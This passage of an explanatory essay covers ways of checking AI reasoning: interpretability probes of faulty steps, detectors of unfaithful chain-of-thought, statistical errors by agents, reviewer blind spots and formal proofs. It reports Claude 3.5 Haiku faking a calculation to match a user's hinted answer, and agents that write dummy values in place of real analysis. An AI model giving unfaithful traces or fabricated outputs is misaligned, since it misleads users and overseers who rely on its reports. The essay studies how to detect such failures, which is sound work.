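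| Arithmetic expressions | 76 | 92 | 55 and 70 | 91 |
| School word problems | 63 | 70 | 44 and 57 | 71 |

The classifier beat every other method on the task it was trained on, but it transferred badly. After training on arithmetic expressions, it scored 57 on word problems, below the 63 of a method that used only the model's output probabilities. So there seems to be no general sign of faulty reasoning that a classifier could learn from one task and detect in all others.

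A score of 92 also overstates how useful the classifier is, because errors were rare. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and the classifier had to flag 37% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the errors. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms.

The lead over simpler methods may be partly due to weak baselines. The probes that Zhao and colleagues trained for comparison scored only 54 on arithmetic, barely better than guessing. Sun and colleagues' probes detected wrong sums with over 90% accuracy, although on a different model and an easier task. Their probes read the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole step, which could easily blur the signal.

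The classifier still scored 86 on arithmetic when the graph came from the end of the previous step, before the model had written the faulty one. The error may already have been developing by then, or the classifier may have learned to recognise when the next step is hard rather than when it is wrong. Either way, it can only flag steps that look wrong. It uses counts and strengths and ignores what the features mean, so it can't distinguish a missing method from a misapplied one.

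### Turning 105 into 147

The interventions in the same study bear more directly on that question. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The brackets require adding 5 and 9 to get 14, adding 7 to get 21 and multiplying by 7 to get 147. The model got 14 but then chose the wrong operation, correctly multiplying 14 by 7 to get 98 and then adding 7 to get 105.

The classifier flagged the second step. The researchers found in the graph that a last-layer feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. They ran the model again up to that point and held this one feature at zero. The model now wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147.

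This suggests that the model had the right procedure and that something had overridden it. The researchers only removed an influence toward multiplying, so the network must already have been able to follow the brackets. Llama also got 95% of expressions with three operations right, so this was probably a slip. A second attempt might well have corrected it with a tiny fraction of the effort.

However, the intervention may have been little different from forbidding the model to write "Multiply", because a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next word. The expression's only operations are addition and multiplication, so blocking one more or less leaves only the other. To rule this out, researchers would have to suppress the feature in many failed solutions and check that this corrects them more often than suppressing other features or trying again would. They should also check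 that it doesn't spoil correct solutions.

In a second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly got 41 inside the brackets, then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41. The model probably had this procedure available, but the evidence is weaker here because strengthening a feature adds a push towards multiplying, much like a hint in the prompt.

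Both corrections took place in the substitute network, which only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, used the substitute to form hypotheses and then ran their interventions on the original model. Two successes with one 8-billion-parameter model can show that such a correction is possible, but not how often errors are of this kind. Zhao and colleagues describe their system as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end processors, and every step of every solution needs its own graph.

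### Comparing the computation with the written trace

Tests that plant a hint can show that it changed the answer, and a graph can sometimes show how. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine without a tool, but its trace gave the value as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that the model had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find what the cosine would have to be. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. On an easier problem that used the square root of 64, the model calculated the root properly and ignored the user's suggestion.

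Someone marking only the trace would record a wrong cosine value, but the graph shows that the model didn't attempt the calculation. But the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find, and the graph doesn't explain why the model used the user's answer.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that models often run several computations in parallel while they write out their reasoning, some following the written steps and others taking shortcuts. It may then be impossible to say clearly whether the written steps or a shortcut produced the answer.

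Two studies from 2026 tried to automate the comparison. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) drew small attribution graphs for a few important tokens in each sentence of a trace by Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how far the pattern of these graphs differed from the pattern of the sentences, and treated a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness. Their method was right for 69% to 78% of traces, depending on the subject, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text. It also needed about half as much memory as the method of Zhao and colleagues, which ran out of memory on two of the four sets of questions.

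Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translated the activations at each layer into the words those activations made the model more likely to write. They tracked these words across the layers and along the trace, and trained a classifier on the differences between faithful and unfaithful examples. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 74% on a Qwen3 model and on Llama 3.1, roughly 9 points above the best alternative for each model. In faithful traces, words related to the question and to checking stayed prominent, while in unfaithful traces, words for explaining and reporting became dominant early.

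Both studies rely heavily on FaithCoT-Bench, so their classifiers learned to use internal evidence to predict labels that experts assigned from the text alone. A high score shows that traces experts judge unfaithful tend to have unusual activations. It can't show that the classifier is right when it disagrees with the experts, which is when looking inside the network should be most valuable. The "external" measurement in Shen and colleagues' comparison also comes from the model's activations as it processes the sentences, so the study compared two internal measurements.

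There is less evidence about larger models. The rules of thumb for arithmetic appeared in a model with 70 billion parameters, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their signs of error would appear in one that large. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) still describes this kind of tracing as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. To reduce the labour, *ADAG* (2026) has one language model describe each group of features and another score the descriptions. All of these methods need access to the network itself, so only the developer of a closed model, or someone the developer gives access, can use them on it.

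## Deciding how far to rely on a model's analysis

Most people who have to decide whether to use a model's analysis can't look inside the network. They can still check the analysis itself, and the stages at which errors enter suggest an order for doing so:

| Check | What a failure means | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method fit the question? | The analysis answers a different question | An expert, or whoever asked the question |
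| Do the method's conditions hold? | The result may be meaningless even if every step is right | A program for conditions it can measure, an expert for the rest |
| Are the inputs right? | A sound method has the wrong values | A program for units and ranges, a person with the original records for meaning |
| Are the steps right? | The result doesn't follow from the inputs | A program for calculations, a second model for written arguments |
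| Does the conclusion match the work? | The summary claims more than the analysis supports | A second model or any careful reader |

The order of the checks matters because one failure can make the later ones pointless. If the method is meant for a different question, there is no need to check the arithmetic. The exception is an automated check that takes almost no effort, such as rerunning the code, which is worth doing before an expert reviews the analysis.

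### A finding that depends on one tumour

Suppose a model has data on ten tumours and is asked whether mutation count is related to purity, the share of cells in a sample that are cancerous. In nine tumours, purity rises from 30% to 70% in steps of five points, and the mutation counts are 4, 7, 2, 9, 5, 1, 8, 3 and 6. The tenth has a purity of 95% and a count of 60. The model fits a straight line by linear regression and gets a p-value of 0.016. This is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as a finding. The model reports that purer tumours have more mutations.

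Regression fits the question, since it is a standard way to test whether one quantity rises with another. But its p-value assumes that the points scatter roughly normally around the line, and the tenth tumour is far outside that pattern. Without that tumour, the correlation is exactly zero. Spearman's test uses only the rank of each value, so it treats the 60 as just the highest value and gives a p-value of about 0.45. A program can expose the problem by repeating the regression ten times, leaving out a different tumour each time.

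An expert still has to decide what to do about the tenth tumour. Its value of 60 may be real, and Spearman's test measures whether two quantities tend to rise together, not how steep a line is. The 60 could also be a typing error for 6, which would make the correlation 0.09, and the expert can only find out by checking the original record.

The remaining checks find nothing wrong. Anyone who reruns the code will get 0.016 again, and the model's conclusion is what a p-value of 0.016 would normally support. A reader who checked only the calculation and the summary would accept a finding that rests on one tumour. (The Spearman result doesn't show that there is no relationship either, because ten tumours are too few to rule one out.)

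This example simplifies a case in *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026). In the original, GPT-5.4 noticed a few outliers in a real cancer dataset but still ran a linear regression, and it reported a highly significant relationship that a rank test did not find.

### Common errors in AI data analysis

Miao and colleagues built a benchmark of 425 such tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each gives an agent (a model that can run code and act on the results) a hypothesis and a dataset but doesn't name a test. On the 222 hard tasks, which need careful checking of assumptions or contain deliberately damaged data, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion 58.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on these yes-or-no decisions. The model reached the right conclusion with a p-value close to the reference in only 30.5% of attempts. Some mismatches may be legitimate,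 because more than one test can be defensible.

The researchers also examined 213 failures by a small model they trained for this work. They traced 78 to how it specified the statistical model or study design, including 29 wrong choices of method, and 65 to mishandled problems in the data. They found no case where the calculation alone was wrong, so rerunning the code is a poor way to test the analysis of a system like this.

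In earlier work, models also had trouble with the conditions a method requires. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?*, asked models to pick the relevant columns of a table and every statistical test that applied. GPT-4o got 49% of the questions right with one worked example, and 65% when the prompt also explained when each test is valid. For nearly all the models, the most common error was choosing a test whose conditions weren't met, even though the prompt stated facts such as whether a column was normally distributed.

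Six postgraduate students more often misidentified the kind of task, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that people are better at judging whether a test applies. But their scoring counted an error in that judgment only if the solver had identified the right kind of task, so students who misidentified the task had fewer chances to make one.

Other benchmarks found errors at different stages of the analysis. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), in which agents reused neuroscience data, found few simple execution errors. More often, an agent assumed what the data meant without checking, sometimes from a variable's name alone. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) reports that agents usually found the right data but planned the calculation badly or carried it out wrongly. In one case, a search for a book's publication year picked up digits from its ISBN. The two benchmarks use very different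 data, so a user shouldn't assume that either pattern holds for their own data.

Agents also sometimes make up their output. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark in computational biology, has a category for agents that write dummy or formulaic values instead of analysing the real data. Rerunning the code won't reveal this if the code contains the values, but changing the input data might, because the output of a real analysis should change too.

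### Sound analyses that disagree

An analysis can pass every check and still be a poor guide, because most questions allow many reasonable analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data and question but opposite beliefs about immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The pro-immigration agents tended to find that immigration raises support for the welfare state, and the anti-immigration agents that it lowers support. The two groups still disagreed when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

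The reports mostly looked sound. A reviewing model found no major error in 137 of 160 (86%). Three experts read each report in a sample of 40, and the majority passed 31 (78%). The reviewing model agreed with the expert majority on 28 of the 40 (70%), which is about how often they would agree by chance if the model passed 86% of the sample, as it did overall.

The user should ask how many analyses the model ran and what the others found. Miao and colleagues propose having agents run many plausible analyses, then measuring how often one would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Each of their agents' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so running many is often practical. This only helps if the agents explore the options fairly. If they share a habit, such as defaulting to linear regression, they could make a bad result look typical.

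### What a passed review is worth

Suppose 30% of a model's analyses are flawed. A reviewer catches 60% of the flawed ones and clears 85% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 analyses:

| | Cleared | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Sound | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| All | 715 | 285 | 1,000 |

The review has nearly halved the share of flawed analyses, but 120 of the 715 cleared analyses (17%) are still flawed. More than a third of the rejected analyses are sound.

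Real reviewers can do worse. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six models reviewed 600 software-engineering runs, 306 of which contained a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32% of the flawed runs, and its other scores imply that it cleared about 83% of the sound ones. At those rates, if 30% of the work were flawed, 26% of the work it approved would still be flawed. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed runs, which would lower that figure to about 15%, but it cleared fewer than half of the sound ones.

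A second review lowers the share of flawed work among analyses that pass both reviews to 9%, if the second reviewer has the same rates as the first and its misses are independent of the first's. But similar models probably miss some of the same flaws, since they learn from much of the same text. They also usually read the same report, and if the report doesn't mention the tenth tumour, a reviewer who sees only the report can't object to it.

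Suppose 60 of the 300 flaws are invisible to every available reviewer, and each reviewer catches 75% of the other 240. Each still catches 60% of flaws overall, so its record looks the same as before. The table assumes that false alarms on sound work are independent:

| Reviews passed | Flawed, if misses are independent | Flawed, with 60 shared blind spots | Sound analyses left |
|---|---|---|---|
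| 1 | 17% | 17% | 595 |
| 2 | 9% | 13% | 506 |
| 3 | 4% | 13% | 430 |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 365 |

When the reviews share blind spots, the third doesn't improve the result and the fourth makes it slightly worse, because each review discards some sound work while the 60 flaws they all miss remain. The money would be better spent on a different kind of check, such as a program that leaves out one data point at a time or an expert who sees the raw data.

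*AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical theory, gives a real example of a blind spot. Three wrong mathematical statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review until a person found them by constructing counterexamples. This is evidence only about a system reviewing its own work, and a model from another developer might have caught the errors.

A second model should also give its verdict before it sees the original conclusion, because the conclusion could sway it, just as supplied answers swayed the monitors of physics solutions.

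### Finding the first mistake in a long run

An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps to produce an analysis, and the easiest errors to see may not be the ones that matter. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked each run's first mistake, and a model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs into types.

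Mistakes in carrying out actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1% of the total, and planning mistakes made up 24.0%. Only 35% of the action mistakes were originating faults rather than consequences of earlier ones, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes, 74% of memory mistakes, and 75% of mistakes involving tools and the environment.

For example, an agent might assume that a file lists purity as a percentage when it lists a fraction, filter out every tumour below 30, and then get a string of error messages about an empty table. All of these errors come from one wrong assumption about the input, so fixing the commands wouldn't help. Counting the errors would wrongly suggest that the agent is bad at running code.

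Action mistakes are so common, though, that those not caused by other mistakes still account for about 16% of all the mistakes. The division between original mistakes and consequences is also only moderately reliable, because two models that classified the mistakes often disagreed about which were consequences. Their agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. This need not conflict with the 45% figure, because they looked for the reasons a whole run failed, while Rahman's group counted every mistake in a run, and a single bad plan can cause many failed commands.

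Mistakes also tend to follow one another. In the software-engineering tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so checking the last step is a poor way to find out whether a run went wrong.

Finding the first mistake is hard for models too. The best of the six reviewers located it exactly in 27% of the flawed software-engineering runs and 32% of the flawed computer-use runs. Training on the annotated runs helps, however. A reviewer with only 4 billion parameters, trained this way, raised an agent's success on one computer-use benchmark from 81.8% to 90.2% by choosing the best of several attempts.

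Feedback from the environment may matter even more than a reviewer. Software agents solved the task in 72% of runs that contained a mistake, probably because failing tests exposed the problem, while computer-use agents solved it in 19% of such runs. The researchers treat this comparison as provisional. A user can often add such feedback by requiring the agent to test intermediate results, for example by reporting how many tumours remain after each filter. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, so they may have no first mistake to find.

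### Formal proofs

Checking is strongest when a program can verify every step of an argument. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows. To use a theorem, a proof in Lean must also establish that the theorem's conditions hold, so the kernel rules out the kind of selection error in the regression example.

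In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is the change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. No other variable has an influence above 0.02.

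The conjecture says that a polynomial of degree d whose value has variance v always has some variable with an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d. PSI's system, using a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it.

Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). His reasons for believing it were that Lean had certified it and that human experts had gone through it and understood it. Expert review is still needed because Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, and someone has to confirm that this statement matches what mathematicians meant.

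*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how easily a translation can go wrong. A standard theorem says that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, reaches its maximum. That means there is one point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. If the translator puts y before x, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x where the function is at least as large as at y", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this version, and a careless reader might think that the machine had proved the original theorem.

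Such faults are common in test problems. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Many of the other warnings may be harmless, and the same fault can appear in several variants. One common hazard is that Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0.

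A Lean certificate may also be weak evidence that an accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. The model had to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, which shows that the claim is true but not that the supplied argument is correct.

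*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so it was less reliable on the steps that a checker needs to catch. The system often repaired a student's mistake because Lean wouldn't accept the faulty version.

The conclusions people draw from a theorem also need checking. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told his many followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson points out that the theorem rules out only large speedups on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which most researchers already doubted were possible. It doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring numbers, for example, because that algorithm relies on a repeating pattern in its input. Lean had checked every step of the proof, but the error was in the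 conclusion of the computer scientist's summary.

### When slips are better than a missing method

A model that knows the right method but sometimes misapplies it is usually more useful than one that lacks it, provided the errors vary from run to run. If a model gets an analysis wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three runs will be wrong at most 2.8% of the time. A model that always uses linear regression will report 0.016 in all three runs, so taking the majority won't correct the error.

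Some errors vary between repeated runs and others recur. Most of the agents' errors in *Neurodata Without Boredom* varied, so comparing runs should reveal many of them. In the hypothesis-testing benchmark, GPT-5.4 met the stricter standard on hard tasks in 30.5% of single attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance on every task, it would succeed at least once in three tries on about 66% of the tasks. The actual figure was 39.2%, so its failures were concentrated on the same tasks. Rerunning the analysis would seldom have fixed those failures, although some may have been counted as failures because the reference analysis isn't the only reasonable one.

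A known method deserves less trust when it looks so competent that people don't check whether its assumptions hold. A model with no method for a problem may produce code that crashes or an obviously absurd answer, so the user knows to look elsewhere. But a misapplied regression can have tidy code, a familiar name and a small p-value, which give the user no reason to suspect a problem.

The look of a proof can mislead experts too. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson called an earlier attempt to prove his conjecture "very approachable and clear" before he had studied it. The attempt was 19 pages long and used the ideas he expected a proof to need, but it turned out to be wrong.

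How far to rely on a model's analysis depends on which errors the user can rule out. If a program has confirmed the inputs and the calculation, and the method's conditions plainly hold, occasional errors elsewhere may be tolerable for a low-stakes decision. If the result depends on a condition that nobody has checked, an expert should check that condition before anyone repeats the calculation, however good the rest of the work looks.
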